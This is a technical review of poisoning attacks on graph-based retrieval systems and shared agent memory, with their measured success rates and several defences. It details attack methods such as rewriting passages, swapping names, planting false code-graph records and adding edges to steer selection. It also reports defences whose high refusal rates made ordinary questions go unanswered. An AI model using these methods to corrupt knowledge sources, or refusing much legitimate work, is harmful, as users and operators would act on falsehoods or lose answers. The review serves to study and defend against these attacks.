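Their targeted attack aims to change the answer to one question. It first picks an entity that the question depends on and looks for the community where an edit would have the most effect. Each community gets the score

$$V = \frac{(1 + D_e)(1 + C_e)}{\log(1 + L)}$$

where $D_e$ measures how many links the entity has within the community, $C_e$ measures how often it lies on the shortest paths between other entities, and $L$ is the length of the community's summary. The attacker wants a central entity and a short summary, although length makes little difference. A summary of 1,000 words instead of 500 lowers the score by only about 10%.

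The attacker then collects the passages that mention the entity or its immediate neighbours. They rank these passages using a second score, based on the centrality of the passages' entities, their similarity to the question and their emotional tone. Finally, a language model rewrites the top few, changing facts or tone while keeping the style.

The success rate averaged 91.3% over three documents: *The Little Prince*, and Wikipedia's pages on the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the Japanese asset price bubble. PoisonedRAG averaged 70.4% on the same documents. The success rate was 55.8% with one rewritten passage, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three. More edits barely raised it further.

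The attacker may need more access than Wen and colleagues suggest. They say the attacker can't see the constructed graph, but their method uses that graph's communities and centrality measures. An attacker could build a copy of the graph from public documents, but a language model might extract a different graph from the same text. Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because it requires access to the system's documents.

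The edits are small, but probably not as small as reported. Wen and colleagues highlight an attack that changed 48 of 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, or about 0.05%, but this was their smallest attack on the book. The average was 155 words. The reported total also looks wrong, because the book has only about 17,000 words in English, and it may be a count of characters. If so, the average attack changed about 0.9% of the words, close to the 0.8% reported for each of the two Wikipedia pages.

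### Breaking the links between mentions

Wen and colleagues' second attack, which they call universal, is meant to make the system worse at answering every question by stopping it from recognising that two mentions refer to the same thing.

For example, a document might introduce a general by name and later say that "he" ordered a retreat. The extraction step can attach the retreat to the general's node. If an attacker changes "he" to "an officer", the sentence still reads well, but the retreat may be attached to a new node with no other links. The graph then lacks a link needed to answer questions that involve both the general's identity and the retreat.

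The attacker doesn't need to see the graph for this. A language model finds the mentions in each passage and proposes several small rewrites, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest score:

$$I = \alpha S_{\text{entity}} + \beta S_{\text{relation}} + \gamma(1 - S_{\text{vec}})$$

$S_{\text{entity}}$ and $S_{\text{relation}}$ measure how much the extracted entities and relations change, and $S_{\text{vec}}$ measures how similar the new passage is in meaning to the old one. As written, the third term gives a less similar passage a higher score, although Wen and colleagues say that it keeps the meaning close to the original. The limit on the size of each edit may be what keeps the meaning roughly intact.

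Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's page on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince* lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. An attack that swapped in synonyms lowered it only to 85% on both. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, so one question changes accuracy by three to five percentage points, but the 45-point drops are too large for one or two questions to explain.

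The reported damage to the graph is harder to interpret. GraphRAG extracted 347 nodes from the war page before the attack and 327 after the attack changed 60 words. Only 56% of the original nodes remained, a loss of about 150. Some of this loss is probably ordinary variation, because a language model can name and select entities differently each time it reads a text. Wen and colleagues give no figures for building the graph twice from unchanged text, which would show how much of the difference the attack caused.

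### Swapping names throughout the documents

LogicPoison, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, swaps names of the same type, such as one person for another or one date for another. It selects the 5% of names of each type that appear in the most documents, because these probably become the hubs of the graph. It also has a language model work through each target question and list the entities that the answer depends on. The attack then puts the chosen names of each type in a list and replaces every occurrence of each name with the name before it in the list, and the first name with the last.

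Xiao and colleagues describe this as breaking the graph's logical connections. But if the replacement is complete, every link survives under a different name. Suppose the documents contain these facts:

- Ann directed film F, and Ann was born in Lyon.
- Bob directed film G, and Bob was born in Oslo.

The question is where the director of F was born. If the attacker swaps only Ann and Bob, F leads to Bob and Bob now leads to Lyon, so the answer is still correct. Swapping Lyon and Oslo instead changes the answer to Oslo, as does swapping F and G. So when every mention is replaced, the harm comes from changing names that appear in the question or the answer, which the attack leaves as they were. Swapping the names in between should matter only when the software misses some mentions, such as nicknames, or when the language model detects a conflict with what it learned in training.

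On MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini, the share of questions answered wrongly was:

| System | PoisonedRAG | LogicPoison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77.8% | 99.2% |
| GraphRAG | 77.6% | 97.0% |
| GFM-RAG | 74.8% | 93.4% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 68.0% | 88.0% |

GFM-RAG uses a GNN to search the graph. LogicPoison was most effective against ordinary RAG, which has no graph to damage. This supports the idea that it works mainly by making the documents false rather than by damaging the pattern of links. LogicPoison's lead was much smaller in some other tests. On HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, it made HippoRAG 2 answer 66.2% of questions wrongly, compared with 66.0% for PoisonedRAG.

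LogicPoison requires far more access than the other attacks because the attacker has to rewrite every mention of the chosen names across the whole collection. An insider or a compromised supplier of documents might be able to do that, but someone who can edit only a few public web pages can't. Xiao and colleagues point out that LogicPoison adds no text, whereas PoisonedRAG added about 297,000 tokens per dataset on average. But PoisonedRAG's task is harder because it leaves the true documents in place.

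BadGraph, a 2026 attack, also targets the graph's connections, but it does so by isolating an entity's neighbourhood.

### One attack, four sets of results

PoisonedRAG appears in four of these studies, which makes it a useful check on how far their results agree:

| Study | Documents | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | MuSiQue | 84.2% | 53.6% (local), 6.3% (global) |
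| Xiao and colleagues | MuSiQue | 77.8% | 77.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Three long documents | not reported | 70.4% |

Liang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that a graph gives substantial protection against PoisonedRAG. In Xiao and colleagues' tests it gave none.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of success. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system gives the attacker's answer. Xiao and colleagues require only that the correct answer is missing, so they also count refusals and mistakes the system would have made without the attack. Suppose ordinary RAG gets 20% of questions wrong without an attack and GraphRAG gets 40% wrong. By Xiao and colleagues' measure, an attack that spoils half of the correct answers on each would have a 60% success rate on ordinary RAG and 70% on GraphRAG, even though both systems resisted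 it equally well.

Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by also reporting success rates for only the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. By this measure, KEPo's average success rate in GraphRAG's local search falls from 72.2% to 63.1%, and GRAGPoison's falls from 53.8% to 48.6%. Both attacks remain effective, but some of their apparent successes were on questions that the system was already getting wrong.

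An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Xiao and colleagues scored each set of answers twice, once by checking whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text and once by asking a language model whether the meaning was right. For PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG, the success rate on MuSiQue was 59.6% by the first method and 77.6% by the second.

Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. In Chen and colleagues' tests, KEPo succeeded 79.8% of the time against ordinary RAG and 72.2% against GraphRAG's local search, so the graph gave only slight protection against an attack designed for it. Global search reduced the rate to 31.7%, but nano-GraphRAG's version uses only the highest-ranked communities. The original GraphRAG processes community summaries in batches and scores each partial answer, which could make a poisoned community more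 or less likely to affect the result.

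## Which defences work for GraphRAG?

Researchers first tried defending GraphRAG with methods from ordinary RAG, which barely helped. The best results so far come from defences that check each document's source rather than its content. But those results assume that the operator's records of sources are correct, and poison can still get past a source filter through the graph.

### Checks borrowed from ordinary RAG

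Attackers write poisoned text with particular questions in mind, so an operator might reword each question before searching. Liang and colleagues tried this against GRAGPoison, with five rewordings of each question. Across four sets of questions, the attack's success rate fell by 0 to 2.9 percentage points. A reworded question about Stuxnet still mentions Stuxnet, so the search still finds the same node and false relation.

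They also loosened the instructions that restrict the model to the retrieved material, so it could use what it learned in training. This lowered the attack's success by 0.9 to 5.8 points. It was a mild version of the defence because they didn't tell the model to check the retrieved facts against its own knowledge.

Conflicting evidence might make a model's reasoning vary between answers, which would reveal the poisoning. To test this, Liang and colleagues generated three answers to each question, with some randomness, and had a language model compare the reasoning. The comparison stopped roughly 10% of attacks on geographic and medical questions but didn't work on cybersecurity questions. GRAGPoison's text presents the false fact as having replaced the true one, and a model that accepts this can reach the same wrong answer by the same reasoning every time.

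Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, was little better. For poison written by GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.53, close to guessing. For poison written by a Llama model it was 0.68, but catching 80% of the poison meant flagging 60% of the clean text. In a collection of 10,000 passages with 100 poisoned ones, an operator would remove 80 poisoned passages and 5,940 genuine ones. The exact scores are doubtful because Liang and colleagues name cl100k_base as their scoring model, and cl100k_base only splits text into tokens and doesn't assign probabilities. A better measurement might not help much, though, because a fluent false sentence can be as probable as a fluent true one.

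Chen and colleagues had similar results with KEPo, their attack that presents a falsehood as news. In GraphRAG's global search, it succeeded on 41.6% of questions about little-known fiction. The rate stayed between 41.0% and 41.5% under each of three defences: rewording the questions, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious phrases. The last two target planted commands, but KEPo's text contains only a false history.

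### Rating the sources

Liang and colleagues did much better by attaching a trust rating to every passage, in a sentence that gave questionable sources 3 out of 5 and clean sources 5 out of 5. This cut GRAGPoison's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2% to 45.7%. When two claims conflict, the model can use the ratings to pick the true one.

However, the experimenters assigned the ratings themselves, knowing which passages were poisoned. The result therefore measures how much correct ratings help, not whether an operator could produce them. An attacker who edits a trusted source such as Wikipedia would benefit from its high rating. Even with correct ratings, almost half of the attacks succeeded, because the poisoned text still reached the model.

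A full version of this defence would attach ratings to every entity, relation and summary, and use them when ranking what to retrieve. Liang and colleagues didn't build it because it would mean re-engineering GraphRAG. It would also need a rule for descriptions merged from trusted and untrusted documents.

### Looking for false facts in the graph

An operator can also look for false facts after building the graph. *Defense against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) introduces HoG-GRAG, which does this while answering a question. According to a summary by He, it splits a multi-step question into ordered steps, checks each step for inconsistencies that poisoning may have caused, and prunes the suspect entities and relations.

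To answer the question of how to block Stuxnet, the system would first find the technique that Stuxnet uses and then find a countermeasure. If the graph contains two competing techniques, the conflict should show up at the first step, before it can affect the choice of countermeasure. The system then has to identify the false one and prune it. Defences of this type, as He points out, weigh sources against one another and don't check the graph against an authoritative record.

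Pruning also can't restore a true fact that is no longer in the graph. GRAGPoison leaves the true facts in place, but the LogicPoison attack by Xiao and colleagues swaps names throughout the documents, so the correct relation may be missing from the graph.

*Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether cleaning can find well-made false facts. Its system, AURA, uses poisoning to protect a knowledge graph and is meant to make a stolen copy worthless. AURA plants plausible false facts throughout the graph and marks them with encrypted tags. The owner uses a secret key to identify the false facts and remove them before they reach the language model, while a thief without the key can't tell them from real ones.

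In a test on MetaQA, a set of questions about films, a system using the stolen graph gave wrong answers to 94.7% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Wang and colleagues then tried to clean the graph, which contained 252,145 planted facts:

| Cleaning method | What it looks for | Planted facts found |
|---|---|---|
| OddBall | Unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec checks | Facts that don't fit their surroundings | 3.3% |
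| SEKA | Both kinds of anomaly | 5.5% |
| TransE | Facts with implausible embeddings | 19.8% |

Wang and colleagues trained TransE on the original, clean graph, which a real thief or a victim of poisoning wouldn't have. Even so, TransE left 80.2% of the planted facts in place. After this cleaning, the stolen system still failed on 82.3% of the questions it would otherwise have got right.

The planted facts survived because AURA makes them look normal. It uses models such as TransE to choose false links that score as plausible, and a language model to invent entities that fit their neighbours. An attacker could do the same, though probably less well, since AURA's owner can see the whole graph and plant as many facts as needed.

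The owner's filter, by contrast, removed every planted fact. The owner's system gave the same answers as with the original graph, and total response time rose by at most 14%. This worked because the owner had recorded which facts were false when planting them. The victim of a real attack has no such list and would have to rely on records of each fact's source.

### Training the model on corrupted graphs

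Fei, Fei and colleagues, in *DMI-RAG*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, proposed making the language model itself more resistant. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Semantic corruption changes what a relation means, for example from "treats" to "causes". Structural corruption adds or removes links, so that a chain of facts breaks or leads to the wrong place. Training maximises an objective with one term for each:

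$$J(\theta) = I_{\text{sem}}(A; G \mid Q) + \lambda\, I_{\text{struct}}(G; G^{+} \mid Q)$$

$Q$ is the question, $A$ is the answer, $G$ is the retrieved part of the graph, $G^{+}$ is a harmlessly altered copy of $G$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the first term, the model learns to prefer answers based on clean graphs to answers based on corrupted ones. For the second, it learns to represent $G$ and $G^{+}$ similarly and corrupted graphs differently. Another model supplies the corrupted examples and learns to make them harder as training continues.

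The tests corrupted up to 30% of a graph taken from Wikidata, with equal shares of added, deleted and altered facts. The table shows the share of HotpotQA questions answered exactly right:

| Training method | Clean graph | 30% corrupted | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2% | 19.5% | 49.0% |
| RobustRAG | 41.7% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| ATM (best rival) | 43.1% | 30.2% | 29.9% |
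| DMI-RAG | 46.2% | 39.8% | 13.9% |

Removing the semantic term lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, and removing the structural term lowered it by 2.2. Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 graphics processors, and the finished system took 38% longer to respond.

A defence that tolerates widespread corruption may not protect against a targeted attack. The graph, Wikidata5M, has about 20 million facts, so corrupting 30% of them means about six million changes. The attacker in *RAG Safety* added at most 20 triples per question, each where the system was likely to look. A few false facts placed this way among true ones could be harder to recognise than widespread corruption.

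Fei and colleagues also describe three adaptive attacks by an attacker who knows the defence fully. They found that corruption designed to fool one part of the model became easier for the other part to detect, and in one scenario the detection rate stayed at 100%. But they don't report how accurate the answers were under these attacks, and a system that detects corruption could still answer wrongly. The result needs fuller testing, because adaptive attacks broke most of the GNN defences that had looked strong in earlier tests.

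RobustRAG, one of the competing methods in the table, applies the voting idea behind the GNN certificates to groups of retrieved passages, so that a corrupted minority can't determine the answer. This is harder to guarantee for GraphRAG, because the system may merge several documents into one description. A single poisoned document could then influence several groups, unless the operator builds a separate graph for each group.

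### Three defences in one system

Researchers usually test defences separately, which doesn't show how they work together. A November 2026 master's thesis by He tested three defences in every combination. The hypotheses and success criteria were registered before any attack. The tests used LightRAG, which answered 150 questions about UK building rules from two official documents. Most answers were values that are easy to check, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

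An attack counted as successful only if at least two of three runs produced an answer that contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. By this measure, text poisoning succeeded on 33 of the 150 targets and graph poisoning on 22.

He had predicted the opposite, but this result doesn't show that graph attacks are weaker in general. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The graph attack also left out GRAGPoison's claim that the false fact is more recent, to isolate the effect of the graph. When Liang and colleagues removed that claim from their attack, its success rate fell by 18 points on average.

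The three defences were:

- **Provenance filter:** This re-ranks the retrieved passages by a score with fixed weights, which rises with a passage's relevance and trust and falls with its oddity. Trust is high if the document is on an approved list and its digital fingerprint matches, and negative if the system can't trace it to the list.
- **Value check:** This compares numbers in the graph's relations with a table of official values and deletes relations that contradict the table.
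- **Citation check:** A small language model tests whether the cited text supports each sentence of the answer. If it doesn't, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

He tested the defences against the graph attack only, with 72 poisoned questions and 78 others. The accuracy figures count refusals as wrong answers:

| Defence | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Accuracy, poisoned questions | Accuracy, other questions |
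|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Value check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Provenance and value | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Provenance and citation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
| Value and citation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

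These figures come from one system, one language model and one small corpus, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The differences between the defences are large, though, and two repeats of the tests with corrected software gave the same pattern.

The value check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and most of the attack's false claims were about where a rule applied, which can't be checked against a table of numbers.

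### When a refusal counts as a success

Using all three defences together reduced the attack success rate to 0%, but partly because the system refused to answer. It answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than it did with no defence. Every combination that included the citation check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions and most of the harmless ones.

The usual definition of attack success allows this because it counts a refusal as a failed attack. A system that refused every question would have a perfect score. He found that none of the RAG defence papers reviewed in the thesis reported the refusal rate. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate and the accuracy on ordinary questions.

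LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker in the thesis had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages and could rarely confirm it. In the main tests, every refusal happened because the checker couldn't confirm a sentence, not because it found a contradiction. More precise citations would probably reduce the refusals, so the thesis doesn't show that citation checks are useless.

They wouldn't solve the more basic problem that a citation check tests whether a source supports an answer, not whether the source is true. When the provenance filter was off, the checker's confidence averaged 0.74 for wrong answers that cited poisoned text and 0.64 for correct answers. The answering model's own confidence was no more reliable. Among the questions that text poisoning targeted, only 12% of the answers it rated 5 out of 5 for confidence were right.

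Scoring can also miss successful attacks. One test used planted notices that falsely announced 2026 amendments to three rules. All 18 answers presented the invented value as current, but many also mentioned the real value as the earlier requirement. The scoring method counted many of these answers as correct, although a reader would have followed the false rule.

### How the graph bypasses a provenance filter

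Only the provenance filter clearly helped. It ranked text from unapproved documents so low that none of it reached the model, whatever its content. As with the trust ratings, the experimenter knew which documents were genuine. A poisoned document on the approved list would have passed the filter.

On a clean copy of the documents, the filter had no measurable effect on accuracy. But a variant that detected odd passages slightly differently lowered accuracy by 32 points, so the details of such a filter need careful testing.

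He then added a genuine 2026 amendment to the collection and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly when the amendment was absent and 16 when it was present and approved. The filter should have blocked the amendment when it was present but not approved, yet the system answered 17 correctly.

The amendment had reached the model through the graph. LightRAG had already used it to write descriptions of entities and relations, and those descriptions don't record their sources. The amendment's wording appeared in the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where He could trace it, and in the retrieved passages for none of them. Poison reached the model the same way. With the filter on, a few attacks still succeeded, though none of the cited sources included a poisoned passage. For two such questions, He examined the model's full input and found the false claim in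 the descriptions both times.

An attacker with access to the stored files might not need to poison any documents. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) points out that representative GraphRAG systems keep summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches, with no separate check for tampering.

The thesis also tested attackers who knew about the defences, but the results were inconclusive. None of the three adapted attacks did better than the original. The provenance filter blocked all of their passages, and the citation check, used alone, refused so many questions that little was left to measure. One attack was supposed to revise its text in response to the citation checker, but the software never passed the checker's verdicts back. None of the attacks was designed to exploit the unfiltered descriptions, which an attacker who had read the thesis would probably try first.

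He recommends checking documents before they enter the index, so that unapproved text never contributes to the graph. This would stop such text from getting in through the descriptions, but it would also block the genuine amendment, which had got through by accident. Until someone approved the amendment, the system would answer 3 of the 20 questions correctly, as it did when the amendment was absent.

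## What happens when AI agents rely on a shared or poisoned graph?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a database query. When one of those tools is a knowledge graph, the agent may act on a false fact from it, for example by installing a package or sending a payment. Many agents also save what they learn to a graph shared with other agents or users, so the edges one party adds can affect everyone else.

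### False facts in a company's code graph

*Oracle Poisoning* describes attacks on a working graph of a large body of software. The graph has about 42 million nodes, and its edges record relationships such as which functions call each other and which packages a project needs. Agents query it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The MCP tools shared one database connection with write access, so anyone who could query the graph through them could also change it.

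The researchers designed six scenarios:

| Scenario | What the attacker writes | What the agent concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake update | A package with version number 99.0.1 | This is the latest version |
| Hidden dependency | A malicious library behind a trustworthy-sounding one | The library is a normal dependency |
| Missing safeguard | A function that cleans user input but doesn't exist in the code | The program is safe from SQL injection (database commands hidden in user input) |
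| Diverted monitoring | A monitoring account at the attacker's address | The company is collecting its security events |
| Bad examples | Insecure code labelled as standard practice | Developers should copy it |
| Edited record | False review details on an existing function | Someone has fixed the weakness |

They ran the first five on the real graph, using 19 new nodes that they deleted afterwards. They tested the sixth by showing models the edited details, without changing any real record.

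The headline result comes from a separate experiment in which nine models each had 30 trials with a query tool that always returned the records from the missing-safeguard scenario. The models had to answer yes or no to whether the function was protected against SQL injection. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. A repeat with a live poisoned test database gave similar results. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers included caveats, and counting those as doubtful would lower its acceptance rate to 80%.

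These agents had only one tool and an instruction to use it, so they couldn't have discovered that the function didn't exist. A human analyst who saw only the same query results might have believed them too, but the researchers didn't test this. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the latest.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked three of the models for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tended to give hedged answers without a verdict, so the lower rates don't mean that the models had detected the false record.

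### How convincing the false record has to be

The researchers also varied the attacker's skill, again with the yes-or-no question:

| Level | The false record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Has a suspicious name, such as one containing "hack" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 | Has a sensible name but a detail such as the wrong file extension | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
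| L2 | Follows the naming rules and cites OWASP, a software security organisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L3 | Also cites false code reviews and security tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude's L2 figure counts answers it gave with caveats, but the L1 figures don't. Even at 80% for L2, the jump between the two levels is large. An attacker who can read the graph can copy its naming rules, so reaching L2 should be easy.

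Models were better at rejecting visibly bad content. They accepted the insecure code examples in only 0% to 20% of trials, because they recognised the code as unsafe regardless of what the graph contained about it. All nine models accepted the fake package, which had nothing obviously wrong with it, in every trial.

GPT-5.1 never accepted the false claim when the researchers pasted the records into the question, but always did when the same records came from a tool. Safety tests that use pasted text could therefore miss the problem.

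### Giving the agent something to check against

The simplest defence is to make the agents' connection to the graph read-only. This stops anyone from writing through it, whichever model the agent uses. It doesn't protect other routes into it, such as the software that builds the graph from source code.

Telling the models to verify everything had no effect. Asking them afterwards to reconsider whether their evidence was reliable made each model doubt clean data exactly as often as poisoned data. A prompt that named the false function and asked whether an attacker had planted it worked in 97% to 100% of trials, but an operator could only write that prompt if they already knew which function to name.

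Showing the model an earlier copy of the graph helped it spot new nodes but not edited ones, because a change in a function's review details looks like ordinary maintenance.

Giving three of the models a second tool, a search of the source code, was more useful. The code didn't contain the supposed function, and blind trust in the graph fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%. There were only ten trials per model, and the search gave a clear "not found", which real searches may not. Still, an attacker would have to plant false code as well, and most companies review code changes much more carefully than graph changes.

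### Poisoning a shared memory with one message

An agent's memory is harder to make read-only because the agent has to write to it. Memory also makes an attack last longer. A malicious prompt usually stops working when the conversation ends, but a false memory can affect a different conversation weeks later, according to the security analyst David Kasabji, quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026).

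Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ShadowMerge*, attacked a shared memory built with Mem0, which extracts entities and relations from conversations and stores them as a graph. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can't see or edit the graph and sends a single message. The attack has three stages:

1. Choose an entity that other users' questions are likely to mention.
2. Choose a false relation of the same type as the true one, so that the memory stores the two side by side.
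3. Express the false relation in an ordinary-sounding message that the memory will extract correctly.

The attack works because the memory accepts both relations without resolving the conflict. In tests on medical questions, shopping and office tool use, the agent gave the attacker's answer 93.8% of the time on average. With a version of GRAGPoison adapted to the same setting, the rate was 43.5%. Answers to unrelated questions hardly changed.

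The memories in these tests were small, with about 20 unrelated exchanges and one true exchange about the target, so the false relation had little competition. Doubling the unrelated exchanges made no clear difference, but Luo and colleagues didn't test a memory with many true statements about the same entity. The success rate for the office tasks was 80% on Graphiti, a different memory system, and 92% on Mem0.

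In a smaller set of tests, rewording each message before storing it did not change the attack's average success rate of 91.3%, because the reworded message still contained the same false relation. Luo and colleagues suggest recording who wrote each relation and whether that person has authority over the subject.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps such records. If an agent summarises a poisoned document, the summary inherits the document's low trust, and the system blocks any high-risk action that relies on it. In 2,700 synthetic tasks, the system succeeded 95% of the time but chose exactly the intended response only 73% of the time. The benchmark also identified for the system which sources to distrust, the same advantage that trust labels had in the GraphRAG tests.

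### Changing which true records an agent reads

An agent reads only a few records at a time, and the graph's edges help decide which ones. An attacker who adds edges can therefore change which records the agent reads without adding any records. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) calls this selection steering. Checks on a record's author can miss it because every record is genuine.

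In one example, an agent has to send money to whichever of two authors was born first. A compromised agent that shares the first agent's memory adds six edges, which lift an irrelevant but trusted passage to the top of the results. The first agent then pays the wrong author. Every passage it read passes an origin check, because someone trustworthy wrote each one.

The attacker needs a way to add edges. Graphiti and LightRAG accept edges directly, while HippoRAG2 accepts only text and extracts the edges itself. For most of their HippoRAG2 tests, Fei and colleagues inserted edges straight into the graph. They also tested an attacker who could add only short passages. On 200 questions, these passages changed the selection 36.5% of the time without appearing in it themselves.

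### When an added edge changes the selection

HippoRAG2 chooses records by personalised PageRank, the same kind of random walk as in the recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked. Here the walk starts from the entities in the question, called seeds, and the nodes' shares of it, $p$, satisfy

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,Q^{T}p + \alpha r$$

As before, $\alpha$ is the restart probability, $Q$ contains the step probabilities, and $r$ contains the restart weights. The system selects the $k$ records with the largest shares, five by default.

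Suppose the attacker's edges change $Q$ to $Q'$ and $p$ to $p'$. Subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

$$p' - p = (1-\alpha)(Q'-Q)^{T}p + (1-\alpha)\,Q'^{T}(p'-p)$$

The first term is the immediate effect of the new edges. The second is the later effect as the redirected walk continues, and it shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\alpha$ with each step. The first term alone gives a good estimate.

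Now let the attacker link a seed $s$ to a record $t$ with an edge of weight $W$. If the seed's existing edges have a total weight of $d_s$, its strength, the new edge takes a share $W/(W+d_s)$ of the walks that leave it. Adding up over all the seeds that the attacker links to $t$, the record enters the selection when

$$p_t + (1-\alpha)\sum_s p_s\,\frac{W}{W+d_s} > m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the share of the last record selected. This is the flip condition. It assumes that the seeds had no earlier link to $t$ and ignores any share that the selected records lose.

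For example, suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and there is one seed with a share of 0.3 and a strength of 4. The target record has a share of 0.02 and the cutoff is 0.06, so the attacker needs to add more than 0.04.

- An edge of weight 1 adds $0.5 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.03$. The target reaches 0.05 and stays out.
- An edge of weight 4 adds $0.5 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{4}{8} = 0.075$. The target reaches 0.095 and gets in.

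Any weight above about 1.45 would be enough. But no edge can add more than 0.15, however heavy it is, because it can only redirect the part of the walk that the seed passes on. By this estimate, edges at this seed can't lift a record over the cutoff if it starts more than 0.15 below.

Every number in the condition except $W$ comes from the graph before the attack, so an operator can calculate in advance which questions are vulnerable. Fei and colleagues tested a fuller version of the condition, which also counts what the selected records lose, on a new graph with 732 questions. They recorded their predictions before attacking. With edges of weight 1, they predicted that 34.2% of selections would change, and 35.5% did. With edges of weight 120, they predicted 91.0%, and 94.4% changed. The AUC for predicting which selections would change was 0.99.

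An attack that changes which five records are selected often does no harm, probably because the right record is still among them. In one test, an agent sent money on a simulated ledger, and the attack misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers that the agent would otherwise have got right. In a shared memory, the attack misdirected 14 of 132.

### Counting edges only at their writer's own records

The own-records rule, Fei and colleagues' defence, keeps every record and edge in the graph but changes which edges count in each party's searches. When the system searches on Ann's behalf, an edge that Bob added counts only if it touches one of Bob's records. If Bob linked the seed to Ann's record in the example above, the search would ignore his edge and the record would stay at 0.02.

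The rule also covers text. If Bob writes a passage that closely matches Ann's question, it can still rank highly, but it can't pass its matching score to its neighbours. Bob's passages also can't dilute the restart weights of the entities in Ann's question.

For PageRank, Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what Bob can still do. Let $A$ be the set of his records that touch the edges he changes, and let $\omega$ and $\omega'$ be the shares of the walk before and after, leaving out walks that restart at his records. On everyone else's records, if his changes leave the restart weights alone,

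$$\|\omega' - \omega\|_1 \le \frac{2}{\alpha}\big(\omega(A) + \omega'(A)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the changes in all the shares. The proof uses two walks, one on each graph, that take the same steps until one of them reaches a record in $A$. A walk that reaches $A$ ends on arrival with probability $\alpha$, so the chance of reaching $A$ is at most $\omega(A)/\alpha$ on the old graph and $\omega'(A)/\alpha$ on the new one. If neither walk reaches $A$, Bob's changes make no difference.

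If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the gap between the last selected record and the next one is 0.04, Bob can swap two of Ann's records unseen only if $\omega(A) + \omega'(A)$ is at least 0.01. Fei and colleagues also prove that no filter that evaluates each edge by its writer and endpoints could keep more of Bob's edges and still provide this kind of protection.

Bob's only remaining useful move is to attach many of his own records to the seeds, so that they absorb walks that would have reached Ann's records. With an unlimited number of records, this would push the right record out of the results on 9.7% of questions in the main test. Getting close to that rate took thousands of records, and on most of those questions some of Bob's records also appeared in the results, where an author check could find them.

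The guarantee applies to each writer separately, so someone with many accounts could get around it. It also depends on knowing who wrote each edge. A system that merges several people's statements into one description, as LightRAG does, would need to keep a record of who wrote each statement.

### Why dropping nearby records backfires

Fei and colleagues compared the rule with other defences on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people. One speaker was the victim and the other the attacker. More than half of the 694 questions needed something that the other speaker had said, so ignoring that person was costly. In the table, recall is the share of relevant records that HippoRAG2 selected without an attack. The last two columns show how often it selected at least one correct record under two kinds of attack:

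| Defence | Recall, no attack | Edges to a wrong record | Edges to the correct record's entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% | 47.2% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Remove all the other speaker's edges | 33.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Drop selected records within one link of a suspect edge | 21.0% | 54.2% | 47.2% |
| Drop selected records within two links | 0.1% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
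| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

Dropping records within two links of a suspect edge did far worse than no defence, even though the system was given the exact edges the attacker had added. One end of each edge was an entity in the victim's question, so the defence discarded the records that mention this entity, which are the most likely to answer the question, along with the attacker's target. An attacker who knew about this defence could choose which records it would discard.

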